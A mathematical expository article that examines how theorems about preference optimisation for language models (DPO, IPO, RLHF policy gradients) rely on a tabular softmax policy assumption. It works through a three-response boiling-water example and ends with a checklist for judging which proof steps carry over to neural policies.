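# The Tabular Softmax Assumption in Theories of Preference Optimisation for Language Models

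## Preference optimisation and the policy with one logit per response

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then shifts probability towards the preferred kind of response. A response is a complete text, and most of the theory treats it as a single action, although a real model writes it token by token. A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each response given a prompt.

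Many theorems about these methods assume a tabular softmax policy, in which each prompt-response pair has its own score, or logit, and training can change any logit without affecting the others. Real models, however, compute every logit from one set of shared weights, so a change made for one response also affects others. What such a theorem implies for a real model therefore depends on which steps of its proof require logits to change independently. The first steps to check are those in the derivation that most of the theory builds on.

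### Rewards, comparisons and the penalty

Suppose that a model receives the prompt "At what temperature does water boil?" and can return only three responses:

- *a*: "At 100 °C."
- *b*: "At 100 °C at sea level, and lower in the mountains."
- *c*: "At 90 °C."

A softmax policy turns their logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If all three logits are 0, each response has probability 1/3. In this example, this uniform policy is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The rewards, which measure how good people find each response, are 1 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 0 for *c*. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses the same rewards and uniform start for three abstract responses.

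The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects rewards to comparisons. The probability that people prefer one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the example, people prefer *b* to *a* and *a* to *c* with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73 each, and *b* to *c* with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Rewards of 2, 3 and 1 for *a*, *b* and *c* would give the same probabilities, so they could not be distinguished from the example's rewards with any amount of comparison data.

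Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first fits a reward model to such comparisons. It then looks for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and the positive number beta (β) sets its strength. With β = 1, the reference policy in the example scores 1, because its average reward is 1 and its penalty is zero. A policy that always returns *b* has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so it scores 0.90, which is worse than no training. The best policy lies somewhere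 between these two and can be written as a formula.

### The step that needs every distribution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Take one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Since $r(y)=\beta\log\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm of the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}$$

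The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z$ repairs that and yields

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The derivation so far is only algebra, so the last identity holds for any policy, including a neural network. $Z$ does not depend on π, and by Gibbs' inequality the divergence KL(π‖π\*) is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The maximiser is therefore π\*, *provided that the maximisation runs over a set that contains π\**. Rafailov and colleagues meet this condition by optimising over "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning all distributions. In a narrower class the identity still holds,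 but the maximiser is the member of the class with the smallest divergence, and that policy need not have the closed form.

Dropping the prompt also assumes that the policy for each prompt can be chosen independently of the others. The full objective is an average over prompts, but the formula solves for each prompt separately, which is valid only under this assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) omits the prompt from most of its formulas on the ground that every argument applies prompt by prompt. This holds for a table or for the set of all distributions, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so the weights that are best for one prompt may give a worse policy for another.

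In the example, with β = 1, the three terms of $Z$ are in the proportion $e^1 : e^2 : e^0$. The optimal policy assigns probability 0.245 to *a*, 0.665 to *b* and 0.090 to *c*. Its objective value is log $Z$ ≈ 1.31, compared with 1 for the reference policy and 0.90 for the policy that always returns *b*. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, the probability of *b* rises to 0.87.

### From the closed form to the DPO loss

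Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. The idea is to read the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of two policies. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of π\* and fit it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

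$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. At the start of training it is 0 for all three responses about boiling water, and the policy predicts an even split for every comparison. At the optimum it is −0.31 for *a*, 0.69 for *b* and −1.31 for *c*. Each value is the true reward minus 1.31, so the differences between the responses' rewards are correct.

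The loss can be computed for any policy that supplies response probabilities, tabular or not, and Rafailov and colleagues did so for language models of up to 6 billion parameters. The unrestricted class matters when interpreting the minimum of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, equals the implicit reward of some policy, as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. They conclude that the change of variables loses no generality. The policy in the proof is π\*, so "some policy" means some distribution, not some setting of a given network's weights.

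The link between DPO and two-stage RLHF rests on the same assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the two methods have the same optimal policy even when no reward function reproduces the preferences exactly, provided that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser. They observe that the reward-fitting loss of each reward function equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy. Their argument requires that DPO can represent the optimal policy of every candidate reward function.

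### Four ways to write down a policy

For finite sets of prompts and responses, a tabular softmax policy is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta_{x,y})}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta_{x,y'})}$$

with one unconstrained real number $\theta_{x,y}$ for each pair. It can represent any distribution whose probabilities are all positive: set each logit to the logarithm of the desired probability. A probability of exactly zero is out of reach except as a limit, with a logit running off to minus infinity. The KL-penalised optimum never requires this when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, because finite logits $\theta_{x,y}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+r(x,y)/\beta$ produce it exactly. In the example these are 1, 2 and 0 plus a constant.

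The constant is free. If one adds the same number $c$ to all logits of a prompt, every exponential gains the factor $e^c$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\theta_{x,y}+c}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{x,y'}+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{\theta_{x,y}}}{e^c\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{x,y'}}}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Logits of 1, 2, 0 and of 101, 102, 100 are the same policy. Three logits thus carry two degrees of freedom, and a theorem can at best pin down differences between logits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rely on this in proving that their own loss has a unique optimum. As a function of free logits the loss is quadratic, and it is flat in just one direction, the one that adds the same constant to every logit. The logits are therefore not unique but the policy is. (They assume that the sampled comparisons can involve every response the reference policy can return, and no others.)

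Three other parameterisations recur in the literature alongside the table.

| Parameterisation | What training adjusts | Probability of response $y$ | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular softmax | One free logit per prompt and response | Softmax of $\theta_{x,y}$ | Logits 1, 2, 0 give the optimum |
| Direct | The probabilities, non-negative and summing to 1 for each prompt | $\theta_{x,y}$ itself | Entries 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 give the optimum |
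| Log-linear | A weight vector $w$, multiplied by fixed features $\phi(x,y)$ | Softmax of $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$ | With features 1, −1, 0 the logits are $w$, $-w$, 0 |
| Neural | The shared weights θ of a network $f_\theta$ | Softmax of $f_\theta(x,y)$ | Three logits, all functions of the same weights |

The log-linear entry, with its single weight, comes from Gopalan and colleagues. Any increase in the logit of *a* lowers that of *b* by the same amount, and no value of $w$ puts *a* one unit and *b* two units above *c*, so the optimum lies outside the class. A log-linear policy with one indicator feature for every pair of prompt and response has no such restriction, because it is the tabular policy. Even a very large neural network, however, has far fewer weights than there are pairs of prompts and texts.

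Papers use "tabular" in different senses. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) apply it to any policy with one parameter per state-action pair, and study both the softmax and direct parameterisations. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a tabular policy is a softmax policy with a trainable logit for each output. Gopalan and colleagues use the direct parameterisation in their formal definition, but in their introduction "tabular" means only that the policy class includes every possible conditional distribution.

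The difference between the direct and softmax versions is harmless for claims about where the optimum lies, because both cover the same distributions, except that the softmax cannot assign a response zero probability. It does matter for claims about training steps, because the gradients differ. Without the penalty, the derivative of expected reward with respect to a response's probability in the direct version is the response's reward. In the softmax version, the derivative with respect to its logit is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward, so a rare response has a small gradient even if its reward is high.

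Suppose the policy gives *a* and *c* probabilities of 0.49 each and *b* only 0.02. A step in the direct version, once projected so that the probabilities sum to 1, leaves the probability of *a* unchanged and moves probability from *c* to *b*. A softmax step raises the logit of *a* nearly eight times as much as the logit of *b*, even though *b* has the higher reward.

### Where the assumption came from

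The tabular policy came to this field from the theory of policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by following the gradient of its expected reward. In that theory, an agent moves through states and chooses actions. Agarwal and colleagues studied whether these methods reach the best policy, and how fast. They could aim for the global optimum with "complete" classes, which contain every policy, but with restricted classes, such as log-linear and neural ones, they aimed only to match the best policy in the class. Of the two complete classes, they considered the softmax more natural because it keeps probabilities positive and normalised by construction, whereas the direct version needs a projection after each step. A year later, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) added an explicit rate of convergence for a policy with one logit per state and action.

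Preference optimisation adopted this setup, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. This leaves a single decision, so the problem becomes a contextual bandit. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) describe tabular softmax parameterisation as common in earlier work, citing the DPO paper and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper as examples. Gopalan and colleagues likewise write that the design of DPO rests on a tabular policy class.

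The original papers only partly support this. The 2023 derivation of DPO uses no logits. Rafailov and colleagues assume an unrestricted set of distributions with no particular parameterisation, and they then train a neural network as the policy. A table can supply this set and is therefore enough for their closed form, but they do not assume one.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who submitted the first version of their paper in October 2023, come closer to the later usage. They let a policy be any distribution over a finite set of actions, and they prove the closed form over all such policies. They use free logits in two places, a uniqueness proof and a set of simulations. The proof is for identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative to DPO, which uses preference probabilities directly where DPO uses their log-odds. In the simulations the policy is a table, a vector of three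 numbers under a softmax, which they trained for 18,000 steps in each of ten repetitions. In one data set a single response won both of its comparisons. DPO drove its probability towards 1 at every strength of the penalty, while IPO kept it further from 1 when the penalty was strong. They left the test on language models to future work.

### What theorists gain from the table

Exact formulas are one attraction. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) contains a typical result. Its preference loss has a parameter α that controls how spread out the final policy is. "In the tabular model", and with comparisons that cover all pairs of responses, the loss has exactly one minimiser, the softmax of the rewards divided by α, and no other stationary point where training could stall. With α = 1 and the rewards of the example, this is again 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. For DPO the table brings a similar simplification.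 The log-ratio of two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, because the softmax denominators cancel, and the loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\theta_{x,y_w}-\theta_{x,y_l})-(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}}_{x,y_w}-\theta^{\mathrm{ref}}_{x,y_l})\big]\Big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex in the logits. The denominators also cancel in a neural policy, but its logits are complicated functions of the weights, so the problem is no longer convex in the weights.

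A table is also attractive because it has no architecture. Shi and colleagues find that the speed of convergence depends on how the two responses shown to the judge are chosen, and in a table this difference cannot come from the depth of a network or the quality of its features. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* similarly uses tabular policies to prove that some reward models take longer to optimise against than others. It then reports experiments with standard language models, since a proof for the table does not by itself extend to them.

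Even with a table, the penalised reward objective remains non-concave in the logits. In the boiling-water example, suppose β = 1, the logits of *a* and *c* are fixed at 0, and only the logit of *b* varies. The objective levels off at about 0.09 as that logit falls without limit and at 0.90 as it rises without limit, with a peak of 1.27 in between. A concave function that is not constant must fall without bound in at least one direction, but this one levels off in both.

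## Tracing the assumption through a convergence proof

The DPO loss of a tabular policy is convex in the logits, so gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that the number of steps this takes depends on the sampler, the distribution that supplies the two responses to be compared. Their proofs are short, and a reader can check nearly every line on an example with three responses and see exactly where the proofs use the free logits.

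### The error and the samplers

For two responses to the same prompt, the error δ is the true reward gap minus the implicit reward gap:

$$\delta(y,y')=\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big]$$

If δ is zero for every pair, the policy is the KL-penalised optimum π\*. If δ is small, the policy is nearly optimal. Shi and colleagues show that its shortfall on the penalised objective is at most the average of δ(*y*, *y′*), with *y* sampled from π\* and *y′* from the current policy.

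They compare three samplers:

- The uniform sampler draws both responses uniformly from the set of all responses.
- The reward-guided mixture draws some pairs uniformly. In the others, it draws the first response with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and the second with probability proportional to $e^{-r(y)}$, so good responses tend to meet bad ones. It requires the true rewards, which nobody has, and serves only to explain the idea.
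- The policy-guided mixture does the same with the implicit reward in place of the true one, so it is available during training.

The theorems assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that training starts from the reference policy and that the learning rate η is $1/(\beta^2 n)$, where $n$ is the number of responses. The main theorems also assume exact gradients, as if every pair had been judged infinitely often, so the sampler affects training only through the weight $w(y,y')$ that each pair receives in the gradient. With the scaling that Shi and colleagues use to compare samplers at a common learning rate, the uniform sampler gives every pair a weight of 4.

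Let Δ be the error in the predicted preference probability, that is, σ of the true reward gap minus σ of the implicit reward gap. One gradient step then adds $\eta\beta\sum_{y'}w(y,y')\,\Delta(y,y')$ to the logit of *y*. Subtracting the same expression for *y′* gives the recursion on which all the proofs rest:

$$\delta_{t+1}(y,y')=\delta_t(y,y')-\eta\beta^2\sum_{y''}\Big[w(y,y'')\,\Delta_t(y,y'')-w(y',y'')\,\Delta_t(y',y'')\Big]$$

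(The main text of the paper has β where the appendix has β². The appendix is right.)

### One update by hand

Take the three responses about boiling water again, now with rewards of 0 for *c*, 1/3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, a uniform reference policy and β = 1. The learning rate is 1/3. All implicit rewards start at 0, so the errors in probability are:

- *a* against *c*: σ(1/3) − 0.5 = 0.0826
- *b* against *a*: σ(2/3) − 0.5 = 0.1608
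- *b* against *c*: σ(1) − 0.5 = 0.2311

Each logit moves by 4/3 times the sum of its own errors. The logit of *b* rises by 4/3 × (0.1608 + 0.2311) = 0.522. The logit of *a* changes by 4/3 × (0.0826 − 0.1608) = −0.104, and the logit of *c* by −4/3 × (0.0826 + 0.2311) = −0.418. The gap between best and worst is now 0.522 + 0.418 ≈ 0.94, and its target is 1. The probability of *b* has risen from 0.33 to 0.52, and at the optimum it is 0.53.

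The small shortfall comes from the shape of the sigmoid. Gradient descent on the DPO loss responds to errors in probability, while the theorem is about errors in reward. The slope σ′ converts reward errors into probability errors, and it is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 but 0.197 at a gap of 1. A weight of 4, which is 1/0.25, cancels this factor for pairs of equally good responses but is too small for all other pairs.

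### Why weights of 1/σ′ cancel the linear term

Near the optimum, a first-order expansion gives Δ(y, y′) = σ′(d) δ(y, y′) plus a remainder of order δ², where $d$ is the reward gap of the pair. If the weight of the pair is 1/σ′(d), the slope drops out, and the sum in the recursion becomes

$$\sum_{y''}\big[\delta(y,y'')-\delta(y',y'')\big]=n\,\delta(y,y')$$

plus terms of order δ². The equality holds because errors add up along a chain: the error of *y* against *y″*, minus that of *y′* against *y″*, is the error of *y* against *y′*, whichever response *y″* is. The recursion reduces to

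$$\delta_{t+1}(y,y')=(1-\eta\beta^2 n)\,\delta_t(y,y')+\text{terms of order }\delta_t^2$$

and the learning rate $1/(\beta^2 n)$ makes the bracket zero.

The two mixtures supply these weights. The sigmoid satisfies $1/\sigma'(d)=2+e^{d}+e^{-d}$. In the reward-guided mixture, the uniform part contributes the 2 and the guided part $e^d+e^{-d}$. In the example, the weights are 4.11, 4.46 and 5.09 for gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The policy-guided mixture evaluates the same expression at the current implicit gap, which approaches the true one during training. Newton's method makes this same correction when it solves an equation, dividing the remaining discrepancy by the slope at the current point.

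Only a squared error remains after the cancellation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the second derivative of σ is at most 0.097 and the slope of σ at the true gaps is at least 0.196. For the reward-guided mixture, the largest error after an update is therefore at most half the square of the largest error before it. This is quadratic convergence, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Under linear convergence, each step multiplies the error by a factor below 1 and so adds a fixed number of digits.

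For uniform sampling, Shi and colleagues prove only linear convergence. They show that the implicit gaps never exceed 1.214 during training. The slope of σ is therefore at least 0.1765, so each update multiplies the error bound by 2 − 8 × 0.1765 ≈ 0.588. The table compares their bounds with the actual errors in the example, computed from the recursion.

| Sampler | Bound on the error after *T* updates | Bound at *T* = 5 | Largest error in the example after 1, 2 and 3 updates |
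|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^T$ | 0.070 | 0.059, 0.0095, 0.0016 |
| Reward-guided mixture | $0.5^{2^T-1}$ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.136, 0.0034, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Policy-guided mixture | $0.611^{2^T-1}$ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.059, 0.0006, 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first policy-guided update is identical to the uniform one, because all implicit rewards are still zero and every weight is 4. The two differ from the second update onward. The reward-guided mixture does worst at first, because its larger weights make the gap between *b* and *c* overshoot the target, reaching 1.14. Shi and colleagues describe the policy-guided mixture as slightly slower than the reward-guided one. That is true of the upper bounds, but such bounds do not determine which mixture is faster on a given problem, and here the policy-guided mixture is ahead of the reward-guided one throughout.

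### Is uniform sampling really slower?

A slow upper bound might only reflect a weak proof, so the claimed separation also needs a lower bound. Shi and colleagues obtain one from the rewards used above. For any β and any learning rate up to $2/(\beta^2 n)$, they consider starting policies that are close to the optimum but still have some error on every pair. With uniform sampling, the error after *T* updates is then at least $\gamma^T$, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the starting policy. This means the error can shrink by a constant factor per update, but no faster.

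This works only with three or more responses. With two, there is only one gap and therefore one slope, so a well-chosen learning rate would cancel the linear term. With three responses and rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1, the slopes are 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197, and no single learning rate cancels the linear term for all of them. At the example's learning rate, the factor settles at about 0.17, which is far better than the guaranteed 0.588 but still a constant.

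The lower bound also shows that longer steps alone do not produce quadratic convergence, because it covers learning rates up to twice the one in the upper bounds. This matters for a fair comparison because the mixtures give the pairs more total weight than the uniform sampler does (about 9% more in the example) and so take longer steps.

Only the relative weights matter, and a sampler is one way of setting them. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses DPO with updates on one sampled pair at a time and puts the factor 1/σ′ in the learning rate for that pair. The separation is therefore best read as a result about how strongly each comparison should count, not about which sampler finds more informative data.

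### What noise does to the result

Real training estimates the gradient from a finite number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues model this by adding unbiased, thin-tailed random noise to each coordinate of the gradient. The noise scale *s* measures, in units of reward, how far the noise in one update typically moves each implicit reward. If *s* is below 1/576, the root-mean-square error of every pair is at most 14*s* after about log(1/*s*) updates. With *s* = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six updates. For the policy-guided mixture, the theorem adds a filter on guided pairs. The filter may discard a pair whose implicit gap exceeds 1, with a probability that grows with the gap and reaches 59% at a gap of 2.

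The result is weaker than the one for exact gradients in two ways. The rate is linear instead of quadratic, and it holds only down to a floor set by the noise. There is also no matching theorem for uniform sampling. Shi and colleagues explain why noise might make uniform sampling unstable, but they leave a lower bound as an open problem, so they prove the separation between samplers only for exact gradients.

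The threshold of 1/576 is also strict. A variance calculation shows that estimating the first policy-guided update in the example from independent draws, each with a single yes-or-no judgement, requires at least about 2(*n* − 1)/*s*² draws. For three responses and *s* = 1/576, one update needs about 1.3 million judgements, and this number grows linearly with the number of responses.

Simulations fill part of the gap. Shi and colleagues ran all three samplers on small problems with several prompts. With exact gradients, both mixtures beat uniform sampling clearly, and only floating-point precision stopped the error from falling further. With noisy gradients, over runs of up to 3,000 updates, the mixtures kept an advantage until sampling noise set the floor. The simulated policies were tables too, so these runs support the proofs without testing the assumption. (The paper's language-model experiments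 use a modified sampler and are a separate matter.)

### What each line takes from the table

The proof can now be read again with one question in mind: which of its steps would fail for a policy with shared weights?

The proof begins by taking zero as the target for δ. This assumes a realisable optimum, meaning a setting of the parameters at which every implicit gap equals the true gap. A tabular policy always has such a setting, but the log-linear policy with logits *w*, −*w* and 0 has none for these rewards. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for that policy, whatever the sampler and the learning rate.

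The next line replaces the log-ratio of probabilities with a difference of logits, which works for any softmax policy, tabular or not. The chain property of the errors also holds for any softmax policy. The bound on the policy's shortfall holds for any policy, provided that π\* is still the unrestricted optimum.

The proof relies on the tabular assumption mainly in the gradient step. It updates the logit of *y* using only the terms that involve *y*, because in a table the derivative of one logit with respect to another is zero. When the logits depend on shared weights, these terms also change the logit of every response *z* whose logit gradient is not orthogonal to that of *y*.

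A small example is a log-linear policy with three feature vectors of length 1. Those of *a* and *b* have an inner product of 1/2, perhaps because the two texts share the words "At 100 °C", and the vector of *c* is orthogonal to both. The three vectors are linearly independent, so this policy can represent the same distributions as the table, and the optimum is realisable. But half of every change to *b* carries over to *a*, and vice versa. The first update puts *b* only 0.31 above *a*, compared with 0.63 for the table and a target of 0.67. Near the optimum, an update with either mixture removes half of the remaining error in that gap. Convergence is still certain close to the optimum, but it is linear, so the quadratic rate that distinguished the mixtures is lost. The table provides both realisability and separate coordinates, but a policy class can have the first without the second.

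In this log-linear case the recursion is still exact, because the logits are linear in the weights. For a neural policy it is an approximation that holds only for small steps, but the proof depends on a step large enough to remove nearly all of the error at once.

The cancellation requires a response set that can be listed, because the sum runs over every response, the learning rate depends on the number of responses *n*, and the guided draws have to be normalised over the whole set. None of the bounds contains *n*, because each exact update already compares every response with every other. The number of updates therefore stays constant as *n* grows, but the computation per update grows with *n*².

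Shi and colleagues state their results for a single prompt and remark that they extend easily to many. Their slides also restrict the analysis to a single prompt. The extension is easy for a table because the proof applies to each prompt in turn. However, each prompt's gradient is weighted by its frequency, so a rare prompt has a small gradient and needs a higher learning rate to compensate. A table allows a separate learning rate for each prompt, which is not possible when prompts share weights.

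### What the proof owes to other assumptions

The theorem relies on Bradley–Terry preferences as well as the table. They guarantee that true rewards exist, so that δ can vanish for all pairs at once. This is also why the optimal policy is the same for every sampler. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) keeps one free parameter per response but allows general preference probabilities, including cycles in which people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. For any sampler that gives every response a positive probability, the DPO loss still has exactly one optimal policy, but it generally has no closed form. At that optimum, the weighted sum of the errors in probability only has to be zero for each response. The weights come from the sampler, so even with a table, changing the sampler can change the optimum and not just the speed of convergence.

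The bound on rewards is more restrictive than it looks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of at most 1 means that people never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time. The rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the earlier boiling-water example already violate this. With those rewards, the factor in the proof for uniform sampling exceeds 1, so the proof no longer guarantees convergence, although gradient descent still converges because the loss is convex and the step is short enough. The reward-guided mixture can perform much worse. If people prefer one of two responses 98% of the time, the reward gap is 4. The first update sends the implicit gap to 27, and each of the next updates reduces it by only about 1. This happens in a table with exact gradients, so neither of those idealisations causes the problem.

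Exact gradients are a third assumption of this kind. The theorem for noisy gradients shows that without this assumption, convergence is no longer quadratic, even with a tabular policy.

Assumptions play different roles in other convergence theorems. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses DPO training spread over several machines, assumes a log-linear policy with bounded features. It states that its optimisation proof does not need this form. The form supplies concrete values for constants, such as the smoothness of the loss, that the proof would otherwise have to assume. This is far less of an obstacle to extending the proof than an assumption needed to close a recursion, and the argument does extend to neural policies whose log-probabilities and gradients change at a bounded rate. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026)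 also proves very fast convergence for DPO, but its rate is not comparable with that of Shi and colleagues, because it counts rounds of training, each with a fresh batch of comparisons, while they count gradient steps.

### A checklist for other theorems

Four questions bring out what a proof takes from the table:

1. Does the proof treat the unrestricted optimum as a policy that training can reach? Typical signs are the closed form for π\*, or an error that goes to zero for all pairs. Without a realisable optimum, the most one can hope for is the best policy in the class.
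2. Does it update the logit or probability of one response without a term for the effect on others? If so, the rate may fail even for a class that contains the optimum.
3. Does it fix a single prompt, or maximise separately for each one? With shared weights, one then needs an argument that progress on some prompts does not come at the expense of others.
4. Does it sum over all responses, draw uniformly from them, or set a learning rate by their number? If so, the cost of one step may be prohibitive even when the number of steps is small.

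Three more apply whether or not the policy is a table:

5. Do the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model? If they do not, the optimum may depend on the sampler.
6. Are the gradients exact? If they are noisy, how many comparisons per update does the permitted noise imply?
7. How large may the reward gaps be, and what does that limit mean as a percentage of people who agree?

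## Guarantees for policy gradients and self-play

Because the reward objective of two-stage RLHF is not concave even in a table's logits, its guarantees need other proofs than DPO's. They all start from the softmax gradient given earlier, which takes two steps to derive. When the logit of *y* rises, the probability of *y′* changes at the rate $\pi(y')\big(\mathbf 1[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big)$. Multiplying by the reward of *y′* and summing over all responses gives

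$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\sum_{y'}\pi(y')r(y')=\pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)=\pi(y)A(y)$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ is how far the reward of *y* exceeds the average $\bar r$. In a table, each logit therefore moves by the learning rate times probability times advantage. In a network with logits $f_\theta(y)$, a small step moves the logit of a response *z* by

$$\eta\sum_y \pi(y)A(y)\,\big\langle\nabla f_\theta(z),\nabla f_\theta(y)\big\rangle$$

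The tabular softmax is the special case in which the inner product is 1 when *z* = *y* and 0 otherwise. The checklist's second question, about effects on other responses, therefore applies from the first line.

### Global convergence and its rate

Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy reaches the best possible expected reward in the limit. They assume exact gradients, a small constant learning rate and a positive starting probability for every state, which for a language model means that training uses every prompt. If a prompt is left out, a tabular policy's responses to it never improve, whereas a network's responses change as it trains on other prompts, for better or worse.

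The proof is difficult because the best policy is deterministic, so some logits have to grow without limit. The factor π(*y*) also makes the gradient small near any almost deterministic policy, including a bad one, and general optimisation theory does not rule out training stalling there. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, credit the recent global guarantees to analyses tailored to highly structured policy classes.

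The limit theorem has no rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* supplies one, and for a single prompt the argument takes three lines. Let $g_t$ be the shortfall from the best reward after *t* updates, and let *c* be the smallest probability that the best response has at any point in training. The gradient is at least as long as its component for the best response, which is that response's probability times $g_t$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 2/5, one update raises the expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared length of the gradient. Hence

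$$g_{t+1}\le g_t-\tfrac{c^2}{5}\,g_t^2,\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad g_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

The paper uses the earlier limit theorem to show that *c* is positive. If the policy starts uniform over *K* responses, *c* is at least 1/*K*, so the bound is $5K^2/t$. The paper also proves that no tabular softmax policy trained this way can converge faster than order 1/*t*.

The constant in front of 1/*t* eventually stops depending on the start. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, derive its exact limit when the best response is unique. For one prompt the shortfall approaches $(K-1)/(\eta K t)$, or about 1.7/*t* for three responses and a learning rate of 2/5. Neither the rewards nor the initial probabilities appear in it. They determine how long training takes to get to that final phase, and this can be most of the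 training. (For general parameterisations, the same paper bounds only the size of the gradient, which is no guarantee of a good policy.)

### A best response with probability one in a million

Take the boiling-water responses with rewards of 1/3 for *a*, 1 for *b* and 0 for *c*. Suppose that the initial policy gives *b* a probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly. The average reward is 1/6, and the first update with a learning rate of 2/5 looks like this:

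| Response | Probability | Advantage | Gradient | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | +0.033 |
| *b* | 10⁻⁶ | 0.833 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *c* | 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.083 | −0.033 |

The best response, *b*, has by far the largest advantage, but its logit hardly moves. Its probability falls by about 0.06%, because the changes to *a* and *c* slightly increase the softmax denominator, and it keeps falling as probability shifts from *c* to *a*. The equations can be solved if the small updates are treated as continuous motion. In that solution, the probability of *b* reaches a minimum near 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and *b* overtakes *a* after about 80 billion updates. With that value of *c*, the general bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only after about 2 × 10²² updates.

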